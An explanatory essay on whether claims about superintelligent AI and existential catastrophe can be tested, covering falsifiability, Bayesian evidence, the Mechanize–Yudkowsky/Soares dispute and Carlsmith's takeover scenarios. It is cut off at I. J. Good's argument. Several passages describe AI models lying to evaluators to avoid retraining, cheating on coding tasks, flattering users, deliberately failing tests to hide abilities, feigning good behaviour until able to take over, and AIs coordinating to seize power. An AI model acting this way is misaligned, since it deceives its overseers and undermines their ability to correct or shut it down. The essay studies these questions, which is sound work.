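# Whether claims about superintelligent AI can be tested, and why belief and scepticism keep returning

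## What is claimed about superintelligent AI, and what would count as a test

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect companies or governments to build it, perhaps suddenly, and think the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Others regard this as speculation, and some of them also object that no observation could ever prove the warnings wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of the chance of AI-caused catastrophe as far apart as 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

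It is hard to say what evidence would settle this, partly because "this" is several claims. At least four are in play:

- The possibility claim: machines can far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- The timing claim: such machines will exist within a stated period, say before 2035.
- The explosion claim: capability will jump, because AI systems will do the research that produces more capable AI systems (recursive self-improvement) and each generation will speed up the next. The statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.
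- The catastrophe claim: a superintelligence will pursue aims that its developers did not intend (misalignment), and existential catastrophe will follow.

The timing claim depends on the possibility claim. The catastrophe claim also requires a superintelligence to exist at some point, but not by a particular date or, strictly speaking, as the result of a jump. So people can and do accept some of these claims without accepting the rest.

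### Who doubts what

Some people reject the possibility claim even though they expect machines to reach human level at most cognitive work. They think progress will stop there because humans are already near the ceiling of possible intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner and one of the most prominent scientists to worry about catastrophe, thinks they are very probably wrong. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he also argues that such a ceiling would not make anyone safe. A machine that matched the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and he expects that this would be enough to set off rapid progress.

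The claim about timing is likewise separate from the claim about catastrophe. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are confident of disaster but uncertain about the date. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. 42% agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have had nearer dangers in mind, or thought that other people should do the worrying. Only one in ten of those Field contacted replied, and the answers are from early 2025 at the latest,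 so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

LeCun, for example, accepts superintelligence but rejects the explosion claim, which is largely why he also rejects the catastrophe claim. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with time for countermeasures and many well-behaved AI systems to keep the bad ones in check.

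Finally, someone can expect catastrophe but doubt that misalignment is the main problem. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) worries most about the power that superintelligence would give people. In one of his scenarios, a doomsday cult asks an AI for an airborne virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. An AI that did exactly what its user wanted would increase this danger.

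So the word "sceptic" is only informative if we know which claim the person doubts. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) instead distinguishes "denialists", who dismiss the dangers of AI altogether, from "skeptics", who accept some danger but doubt its extent. This distinction leaves out people's reasons for doubt. The paper also sorts sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presupposes that the sceptics are wrong. Its catalogue is still useful because it includes positions that fit none of the four claims. For instance, the computer scientist Michael Littman thought it futile to study the safety of general AI before anyone understood general AI, and compared it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. A person could doubt that such research can work yet while accepting all four claims.

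The reasons for optimism matter because different evidence bears on each. Koçak and colleagues found ten podcast guests who were optimistic because they saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Other optimistic arguments held that designed machines lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Rapid progress in AI would count against the first argument but would not affect the second.

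In practice, though, these beliefs tend to go together. Field found one cluster of experts who see AI as a controllable tool, think the risks are overstated and expect that people can always switch a misbehaving system off. Another cluster sees future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will acquire a drive to preserve itself. This clustering affects how one should calculate the risk of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* breaks the catastrophe claim into steps: superhuman systems will have goals, most of those goals will be bad, and the systems will be able to take control of the future from humans. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the risk as a product of separate probabilities and suggests averaging that product over the values that experts give. The result can be quite different from multiplying the experts' average answers. Suppose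 half the experts give 90% to each of two steps and the other half give 10%. The average answer for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the first group's answers imply 81% for both steps together and the second group's imply 1%, so the average of the products is 41%.

### Refutation, and how to escape it

Most people in this dispute use the philosopher Karl Popper's account of testing. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, and Popper held that only falsifiable theories are scientific. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, the contrast between Einstein and Freud impressed him most. Einstein's theory implied that massive bodies bend light, which was very improbable by the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's measurements of 1919 could have refuted it. But Popper could think of no human behaviour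 that would contradict Freud's psychoanalysis. He concluded that favourable cases are easy to find, and that real support comes only from attempts at refutation in which everyone agrees beforehand what would count as failure.

Popper's criterion suits universal statements, which a single counterexample can refute. "No machine can exceed human intelligence" is a universal statement, and one superintelligence would refute it. Bengio writes that the idea of a human ceiling "cannot be disproved", but that is true only until somebody builds the machine. One machine would also prove the claim "A superintelligence is possible", but no number of failed attempts would refute it. So by the letter of the criterion, the flat denial is falsifiable and the possibility claim is not. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that the denial is better science, but a bare claim of possibility does need a date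 or a method attached before anyone can test it.

The claim that superintelligence will arrive before 2035 is false if none exists by New Year's Day 2035. A single outcome cannot refute a forecast that gives it a 30% chance of arriving by then, or a 1% chance. If AI systems took over most AI research and progress continued at its old pace, that would be evidence against the claim of an intelligence explosion.

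Even when a dated prediction fails, the theory behind it may not be false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem observed that a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, such as those about instruments and surrounding conditions. A failed prediction shows that something in the combination is false, but not which part. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they postulated another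 planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

Both sides of the AI dispute can protect their claims with added assumptions, as astronomers protected Newton's theory by proposing the planets Neptune and Vulcan. If a forecaster predicts that AI will do the work of a human AI researcher by a certain year and it does not, the forecaster can blame a chip shortage or a new law and keep the larger claim. If a model passes a test that a sceptic thought required genuine understanding, the sceptic can reply that the answers had leaked into the training data. Any of these replies might be correct. The Neptune proposal was respectable because it implied something new that astronomers could check. Similarly, a chip shortage should show up in chip prices and delivery times, and a model that has merely memorised a test should do badly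 on fresh questions.

Popper ended up close to this view. He came to accept that theories make predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, and that scientists revise these assumptions all the time. He criticised only revisions made solely to avoid refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this was arguably a substantial retraction. Looking for ways to falsify a claim is still a good habit, but falsifiability becomes a rather poor way to separate science from non-science.

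### Evidence in degrees

A result that cannot prove or refute a claim may still make it more or less probable. An encyclopedia article, *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, makes the same distinction between evidence that fails to prove a theory and evidence that fails even to render it probable. Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. It relies on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false:

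odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose Anna and Ben each give a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that AI systems built with today's methods will be misaligned once they are powerful enough. An experimenter then reports that a current model gave its evaluators false answers, apparently to avoid being retrained. Both accept the report, and both think such a result had a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true.

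They differ over how likely the report would be if the claim were false. Anna puts that probability at 0.6, because models learn from human writing, which is full of deceit, and may reproduce it without this telling us much about more powerful systems. Her likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. In 1,000 imaginary cases, the claim is true in 100, and the report appears in 80 of those. The claim is false in the other 900, and the report appears in 540 of them. The claim is therefore true in 80 of the 620 cases with a report, so Anna moves from 10% to about 13%.

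Ben puts the probability that a model without unintended aims would behave like this at 0.1, because he sees no reason for it to do so. This makes his ratio 8. The report appears in 80 of the cases where the claim is true and 90 of those where it is false, so he raises his estimate that the claim is true to 80 out of 170, about 47%.

The two disagree about what a harmless model would do, though neither has made an arithmetic error or denied a fact. This question is much narrower than the one they started with, and experimenters can sometimes investigate it, for example by rewording the instructions to see whether the false answers disappear. More reports of the same kind would also persuade Anna eventually. Seven independent ones would raise her estimate to about 45%. But seven experiments on similar models with similar prompts are not independent, so she would be right to count them as fewer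 than seven.

The rule also provides much of the discipline Popper wanted from falsifiability, because if an observation raises belief in a claim, its absence has to lower it. If the experimenter had looked for false answers and found none, Anna's probability should have dropped to about 5% and Ben's to about 2%. A proponent of the catastrophe claim breaks the rule by taking deceptive behaviour in tests as strong evidence but treating honest behaviour as no evidence, on the grounds that a clever model would hide its aims. A sceptic also breaks it by taking good behaviour as reassuring but dismissing bad behaviour as an artefact of the test.

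This method's weakness is that somebody has to supply the numbers. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to estimate 0.6 or 0.1, and each figure depends on assumptions about how models work, so Duhem's problem also affects the likelihood ratio. The method still describes the actual dispute better than refutation does. When Koçak and colleagues traced disagreements about existential risk to their roots, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts and only 19% about present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises in the arguments. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agree on the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ mainly over how gradually capability will arrive and whether humanity could recover from a failure. The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models did the extracting and classifying,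 and people on a podcast may not give their real reasons.

### Three complaints under one name

People who call claims about superintelligence "untestable" may mean any of three things, and the remedies are different.

They may mean that the claim rules nothing out. "Superintelligence will arrive eventually" is compatible with every possible history up to the present, including one in which AI research stalls for a century. Sceptics also make such claims. Bengio complains of people who insist that AI lacks "true" intelligence but turn out to mean by "true" "the way humans are intelligent". On that definition, no achievement by a machine could count against the statement. Claims like these can be tested only if the people making them commit to something that could turn out false.

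They may mean that the test would come too late. The catastrophe claim would be refuted if people built a superintelligence with anything like present methods and then lived alongside it safely, but if the claim is true, nobody survives to record the result. Researchers can look for earlier signs in weaker systems, though they disagree about how informative those signs are. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI which people can safely test operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus answers that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp divide. Tests on today's models should apply to later ones to some extent if capability grows smoothly, but may not if it jumps. How much early evidence can show about the catastrophe claim therefore depends partly on whether the explosion claim is true.

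Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that testing is also difficult because a strong enough warning changes what people do. Had someone in the early 1940s shown convincingly that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. If they hadn't built it, the absence of a fire would not have been evidence against the warning. A fair warning is therefore conditional on people carrying on as they are, and if they change course, it should be counted as neither right nor wrong.

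Or they may mean that the claim is too vague to score. "P(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster, is an example. "Doom" can mean extinction, the permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilisation, so two people who both answer 20% may be predicting different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also notes that there is no standard method for arriving at a figure. A word's meaning can also shift during an argument. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, paraphrases a critic's charge that arguments for AI safety work rely on "definition tricks". "Intelligence", for example, can mean skill at solving problems in one sentence and the power to get one's way in the next.

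Nielsen thinks there are respectable reasons for some of the vagueness. A detailed and convincing route to extinction would be dangerous to publish, and any route a human can spell out does not, by definition, need superhuman intelligence. These are fair points, but he says they hold whether the worry is well founded or "total baloney", so they explain why a detailed case is missing but cannot substitute for one.

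But more careful drafting would remove much of the vagueness. Bengio's working definition of human-level and superhuman AI excludes tasks that require physical action, while Nielsen's definition of superintelligence requires the ability to act in the physical world. An AI that outdid every scientist but could not operate a robot would meet Bengio's definition but not Nielsen's. Two people who had bet against each other on "superintelligence before 2035" could then each claim to have won.

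## The charge that the claims cannot be falsified

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the fullest statement of the complaint that no evidence could count against these warnings. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a financial stake in the warnings being wrong. They were replying to critics who say that their work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is their target, have staked their careers on the warnings being right, but neither side's stake shows that it is mistaken.

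As Barnett and the other Mechanize founders summarise it, the book's thesis is that if companies keep training AIs with anything like today's methods, the AIs will end up with preferences very different from ours. Once they are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The founders want the theory to have some support from existing systems, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. If the theory makes predictions about superintelligence but none about earlier AI, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". Living safely alongside a superintelligence would refute it in principle, but too late to help anyone decide whether to build one.

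Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares have responded to surprises. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about how to prevent misalignment well before today's language models existed. According to Barnett and colleagues, they foresaw neither these models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and afterwards maintained that their theory had been compatible with all of it. Barnett and colleagues think the result is the same whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or the claims were always vague enough to fit anything.

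Critics who say the theory can't be falsified also offer evidence that it is wrong. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training. The critics argue that the theory "would most naturally predict" that some of these people would catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, but that as of November 2025 this had happened "rarely, if ever". A theory that predicts nothing can't also predict wrongly. The charge works better as a dilemma. If the theory implies that today's models should show hostile aims, the evidence so far counts against it. If it implies nothing about today's models, their behaviour, good or bad, can't be evidence for or against it.

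Yudkowsky and Soares do treat bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence for their theory. In the book's online supplement, they list cases such as blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users, and say that these look just like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that the listed failings are human rather than alien, which is a dispute about the experiments. If the cases do support the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares should be able to say which behaviour would have counted against it.

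Barnett had made a more modest demand in 2024, in an online discussion of MIRI's public messaging. He believed several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless governments paused AI development worldwide, while his own estimate was below 20%. He argued that a model of reality that supports that much confidence should also yield novel predictions about what will happen before the disaster, so that other people can test the model. This is probably the best version of the charge because it targets the level of confidence, so someone can accept it and still take a 10% chance of catastrophe very seriously.

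Cruder versions of the charge are common. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* argues that no experiment or evidence could affect the forecasts, and that when proponents of the timing claim are wrong, "they just move the timeline". Its example is *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress whose authors later said they expected its events to take somewhat longer. But forecasters should move their dates when events run slower than they expected. It would be an evasion if they did so repeatedly without becoming less sure that the event was coming.

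### Cookies and Ponzi schemes

Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because a company trains its chatbot until it says that it is friendly and here to serve, so its saying so is weak evidence of what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could argue this way about anybody. A co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible goals involving shared cookies are not generous. But we still eat the cookies unless we have specific evidence that the co-worker means to kill us.

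Yudkowsky had already published a story that nearly reverses this one. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), a dialogue, the spokesman for an investment fund says that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of it, and he calls this the purely empirical case for investing. An "Epistemologist" replies that a fraudster who pays early investors with later investors' money would produce the same record. Nobody has observed whether the fund manager is honest, and any prediction of future payments from past ones relies on some theory of why he has been paying.

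In both stories, the innocent and the sinister explanation predict the behaviour seen so far about equally well, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the observer should keep their prior belief. We trust the colleague because hardly any colleagues are poisoners, and we distrust the fund because plenty of funds with returns like that have been frauds. So choosing one of these analogies for AI mostly means choosing a prior probability of catastrophe, and the stories don't help with that choice. Barnett's prior is low because most technologies have turned out well. Yudkowsky and Soares's is high because they think few of the goals an AI could end up with are compatible with human survival.

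The dialogue does deal with the crude charge. When the Epistemologist admits that the fund may survive another two years, the spokesman says that the fraud theory is unfalsifiable, while his own promise is bold and testable. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a coin. If I say that a coin is fair and you say that it always lands heads, one toss has a 50% chance of refuting you and no chance of refuting me, but that is no reason to assume that every coin we pick up in the street is double-headed. A claim can also be true even if it can't be tested in time. Nobody may be able to predict whether a man running blindly towards a cliff will be dead in five seconds, but that does not make "he will fly" the more scientific theory.

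But people can check on coins and funds in other ways. Twenty heads in twenty tosses would be roughly a one-in-a-million result if the coin were fair. An auditor can look at the fund's books, and the Epistemologist can appeal to what everyone knows about human greed and earlier swindles. He has the kind of independent support for his theory that Barnett and colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares lack. The dialogue shows why a claim isn't false just because it can't be falsified, but it doesn't explain why anyone should be so sure of a claim that can't be tested, which is a much better objection.

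### Predicting the end without the path

When asked for nearer predictions, Yudkowsky replies that endpoints can be easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out that reverses the usual pattern in forecasting, but people who argued with Barnett in 2024 gave some good counterexamples. An amateur who plays the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, but the chance that it survives an hour is less than one in a quintillion.

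Barnett accepted that such cases exist, but objected that each of them gives us strong reasons to expect a particular end state. He had seen no comparable reason to expect that AI leads to one in which everybody is dead. The chess analogy supports a prediction of extinction only if the arrival of powerful AI resembles a game that only one side can win, with all the AIs on one team and all the humans on the other. The AI would also have to want to win, and winning would have to mean killing people rather than just ending up richer than they are.

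The examples also imply more about the path than they seem to. Nobody can say when one atom with a half-life of a minute will decay, but about 500 of a thousand such atoms should be left after a minute, and a physicist who found 900 would start to doubt the half-life. Our confidence in Stockfish comes from a vast number of finished games.

Climate was the most contested example. A defender of the endpoint reply said that scientists can reasonably predict the climate in 2100 even though they can't forecast the weather two months ahead. That is true, but another participant replied that a projection for 2100 nearly always comes with projections for 2040 and 2070, and would be suspicious without them. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be on the way, though not what colour it is. Climate projections for 2100 also depend on assumptions about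 how much carbon people will emit before then.

This seems the right standard for the catastrophe claim too. Yudkowsky and Soares can't be expected to know which company will lead in 2028 or what the next training method will be, but it is reasonable to ask what their theory implies about systems halfway to superintelligence, as a climate model implies something about 2040. Showing that something is possible doesn't require such predictions. Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that flight was possible without knowing anything about how aeroplanes would be developed, and human brains are similar evidence that intelligence is physically possible. Barnett did not dispute this, or that superintelligence could be dangerous, but he objected to the figure of "more than 80%".

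### Does the charge apply to both sides?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discussed the matter with Barnett in person and then posted a summary of his own position. He thinks calling a theory "unfalsifiable" is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival, which is then equally unfalsifiable. In his view, MIRI's theory and the usual benign theories agree about everything "until it's basically too late". He considers this unfortunate for everyone, but doesn't think it makes either side's theory less plausible. He thinks people who prefer the benign theory should say that they found it more probable to begin with and don't expect any evidence to change this.

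On this account, whether a claim can be tested depends on what its opponents believe. If a dog is in a burning house, the prediction that the fire will grow and kill it can be tested against the view that the fire will go out. But it can't be tested until the end against the view that the fire will grow and somehow spare the dog. Kokotajlo thinks that MIRI was in the first position for years, when most people doubted that human-level AI was coming at all. Many of those people later accepted that it was coming, but they still believed it would be harmless and complained that the remaining disagreement was untestable. He understandably finds this frustrating.

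Another participant objected that falsifiability is not symmetric. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute "Jesus will not come again", but no uneventful day can refute "Jesus will come again". Kokotajlo answered that each uneventful day is still slight evidence against the claim that Jesus will return, if that claim implied any chance of a return that day. The objector also gave the example of a theory on which the sky may be green or not green. Such a theory is defective whatever its rivals imply, because it fits any observation of the sky's colour.

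Likelihood ratios help show what each of them has right. Suppose the next model has a 95% chance of passing its safety tests under a benign theory, and a 50% chance under the vaguer catastrophe theory. Someone who starts out undecided should drop to about 34% for the catastrophe theory if the model passes, and rise to about 91% if it fails. So a vague theory becomes less probable whenever a rival's more precise prediction comes true, even though no single result refutes it. The symmetry that Kokotajlo describes holds only if both theories give the result the same probability, in which case the result favours neither. He is right that "unfalsifiable" does not imply "false". But supporters of the two theories have to write down their probabilities to show whether the theories agree about the near future.

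Mechanize's founders have made claims that are slightly easier to test. They hold that training gives developers fine control over what a model values, and that AI gets safer as companies release it, notice problems and fix them. As evidence, they cite what they describe as a dramatic improvement in how well OpenAI's models follow instructions, from GPT-1 to GPT-5. A series of models that became harder to control as they became more capable would count against these claims. But they too could explain away a great deal of bad behaviour, by calling it a rare, human failing that the company will fix, since humans have done almost every kind of harm.

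Some people who agree that today's models behave well still expect serious trouble, so the models' good behaviour evidently doesn't settle the matter for them. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but his essay is titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that an AI takeover is plausible but that Yudkowsky's argument for a probability above 98% fails.

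Another argument in the 2024 discussion began with the impression that MIRI's researchers had become more confident over the years. If observations made them more confident, contrary observations would have made them less so, and their theory was testable all along. Otherwise, evidence can't explain the change. The obvious reply is that people also learn by thinking, as mathematicians do. One researcher who shares MIRI's pessimism said he was swayed by watching other people's hopes for alignment fail under scrutiny. He therefore predicted that the field would continue to have no clear theory of alignment. This is a real prediction, but it is about researchers rather than machines, and many optimists would agree with it.

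Critics also complain that the case for catastrophe has many branches, so rebutting one route to disaster still leaves others. But aeroplanes can crash in many ways too, and nobody calls aviation safety unfalsifiable for that reason. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of leading to catastrophe, so that the chance of at least one doing so is about 66%. If someone then shows that one route cannot lead to catastrophe, the estimate should fall to 51%, and the complaint is fair against a proponent who still says 66%.

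Kokotajlo agrees that it is fair to ask whether people are dodging predictions, as fortune tellers do. He thinks MIRI does better on this than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo described his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, and put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad above 50%. So even on Barnett's view, a person can expect catastrophe and still make testable claims.

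### One attempt that matters

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI that can be tested safely operates under a different regime from AI that is able to kill everyone. Until an AI has that ability, engineers can test ideas, make mistakes and correct them. Once it does, they argue, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap" between these two periods, they write, and must then work the first time after it.

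The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that having only one attempt is not alarming in itself. When you sip from a new bottle of water, you bet your life that it isn't poisoned, and you couldn't learn from being wrong, but this is fine because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right first time, as engineers did with the moon landing, because they could practise in safer conditions that were enough like the real thing. So the worrying part of the argument is the claim that weaker AI can't provide such practice for stronger AI.

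Experience with today's AIs might mislead us about more powerful ones. An AI that wants something its developers would not allow has a reason to behave well while they can still switch it off or retrain it, and that reason disappears once it can overpower them. S.K., who answered the Mechanize essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, adds that no existing model could take over or survive without people. A model that tried would gain nothing, so it is not very reassuring that models don't try.

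Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp before and after. They point out that Microsoft is already in the middle, since nobody could easily switch it off and it could not easily conquer the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range, where it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and where people can watch for problems and correct them. Similarly, if humans used genetic engineering to produce smarter and smarter people, the enhanced people would eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but humans would have many generations to notice anything wrong.

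Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated something like this and answered with an analogy. If you enslave young dragons, it hardly matters whether they grow up quickly or slowly, because when they are fully grown "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we have no idea whether slow growth would make them easier to tame. That is true, but the same objection applies to the genetically enhanced humans, who don't exist either.

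Suppose a bank raises a clerk's signing limit a little every month. It learns a lot about the clerk's honesty with small sums, but less about what the clerk will do once the limit is large enough to retire on. Raising the limit gradually doesn't remove that risk, but it does make surprises rarer, because a bank with many clerks will find that some of the dishonest ones steal too early. Similarly, if many misaligned AI systems pass slowly through a stage at which takeover looks possible but isn't, some of them ought to misjudge their chances and try. Carlsmith says that people could catch such attempts and learn from them. This prediction can be checked before any catastrophe. Failed attempts would support the catastrophe claim, and a long period without any, among systems capable enough to see an opportunity, would be some evidence against it.

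How much the intermediate stages would count depends on whether anyone would notice misalignment in them. S.K. cites *AI 2027*, in which the leading company goes through several generations of AI but misses the misalignment of one because its researchers can no longer read the system's reasoning. The scenario is fiction, so it shows only that intermediate stages might not be enough. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers*, about early systems of roughly human-level ability, is more hopeful. It proposes giving priority to catching and fixing misalignment. That plan would fail if the gap came early or if the system could hide its faults.

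There may also be no single critical attempt. Carlsmith asks what it would take for AI to have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried, and he distinguishes four cases:

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | Carlsmith's view of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | That AI tries | Possible and worth working for, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist |
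| Several AIs acting together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people may need some powerful AIs to hold others in check |
| Several AIs acting separately within a short time | All of them grab power at about the same time, perhaps because a war has made everyone vulnerable | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them is not enough |
| Several AIs acting separately over a long time | Enough of them grab power, and people fail to correct one case before the next | Easier than the short version, because there is more time to respond |

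The strict argument about one attempt fits the first row best. If people ensure that no single AI could ever win alone, the danger lies in combinations of AIs, and people would have to test how the systems behave towards one another as well as testing each one individually. Carlsmith also notes that people may not know when they have reached a critical point, and that surviving one does not rule out another with a stronger AI.

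### The problem of evil

A decade before the Mechanize essay, the legal scholar John Danaher considered whether any amount of good behaviour counts in an AI's favour if the AI could be hiding its aims. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he compares one step in the case for worrying about AI with one step in an old argument about God. Danaher says he writes from sympathy and wants to "debug" the case, although his title sounds mocking.

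Philosophers have long argued that pointless suffering is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. A standard example is a deer that burns in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Its suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a good God would not have allowed it. "Sceptical theists" deny that suffering is probably pointless just because it seems so. They say that human minds are limited and that we have no reason to think the goods we know about are representative of all goods, so God may have reasons we can't grasp.

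Danaher finds the same move in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Critics had suggested keeping a new AI in a closed environment, testing it repeatedly, and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom answered that an unfriendly AI that is clever enough will behave well until it is too strong to stop, which he called the "treacherous turn". It may also deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide its abilities. An AI that seems harmless therefore can't be assumed to be so, just as sceptical theists argue that an evil that seems pointless may still have a purpose.

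Critics of sceptical theism say that it undermines even obvious moral judgments. If any suffering might serve a good beyond our understanding, they argue, a sceptical theist who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding can't be sure that helping is right. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has a similar but narrower problem, since it only affects what we believe about AI. If a machine can hide its intelligence, a dangerous one may already exist. He asks whether IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might have been hiding its intelligence until it was ready to act.

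Danaher sees two possible conclusions. If suspicion of Watson is absurd, the treacherous turn needs revising and ordinary careful testing regains its value. But if Bostrom is right about what a superintelligence could do, people should worry even more than Bostrom does and stop all AI research now. Danaher does not choose between them. He wants participants in the debate to decide how seriously to take a scenario merely because it is possible, and he suspects that their current standard may be absurdly low.

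Good behaviour is decent evidence about systems that can't deceive their testers, and it gets weaker as they become able to. To carry out a treacherous turn, an AI has to understand that people are testing it, work out what they want to see, and keep up the act. Watson had no known ability of this sort, so suspecting it was absurd, but the same suspicion is less absurd for a system that can recognise a test. The suspicion therefore depends on facts about the system, unlike general scepticism about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Bostrom allowed that there might be a short period in which an AI had begun to think of deceiving people but had not yet hidden the thought, though he feared that this period could end quickly. Testers also have the practical difficulty of measuring an ability that, by hypothesis, the AI may be concealing.

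### What Yudkowsky and Soares have committed themselves to

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that superhuman AI would kill us if people built it "using anything remotely like modern methods" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. A superintelligence that turned out safe after a great advance in understanding would therefore not refute him. This condition is fair if somebody specifies beforehand what would count as such an advance. Otherwise, people could treat any safe superintelligence as proof that the methods used to build it were no longer modern.

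MIRI has long made predictions, but not always ones that could be proved wrong. Its first blog post, in 2007, implied that an AI could make money, charm people and prove famous mathematical conjectures. Few people believed this at the time, and it has held up well. But these were claims about what some AI could do, as a participant in the 2024 discussion noted, so an AI that lacked these abilities in 2025 would not have refuted them.

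Yudkowsky has also predicted, in a passage that S.K. quotes, that there is "a decent chance" AI companies will eventually stop their chatbots from feeding users' delusions, with patches that push the weirdness further out of sight. He gives no date. The prediction commits him to a claim about AI short of superintelligence, but Mechanize's founders would also expect the companies to succeed. They would disagree with him about whether the patches had fixed the problem or only hidden it. To settle that, someone would have to check whether the old behaviour returns in situations the patches were not designed for.

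The book itself makes a claim that is easier to test. Yudkowsky and Soares write that there will be no "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers intend, what training produces and what the AI later does with more power. The last part can't be tested until AI is more powerful, but the rest can be tested on current models. Before training a model, researchers could write down what it will prefer in situations that the training doesn't cover, and then count how often they are right. Frequent failure would support the book, though it would not show that the unpredicted preferences were deadly. If researchers were right nearly every time, and stayed right as models became more capable, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to rely entirely on the difference between AI before and after it gains that power. Lawfare's reviewer listed what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of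 the three questions that the book leaves open, and researchers could start to answer this part of it without building such an AI.

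## What theoretical arguments and formal models can show

The case for an intelligence explosion began as pure theory. I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

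1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Therefore an intelligence explosion will follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

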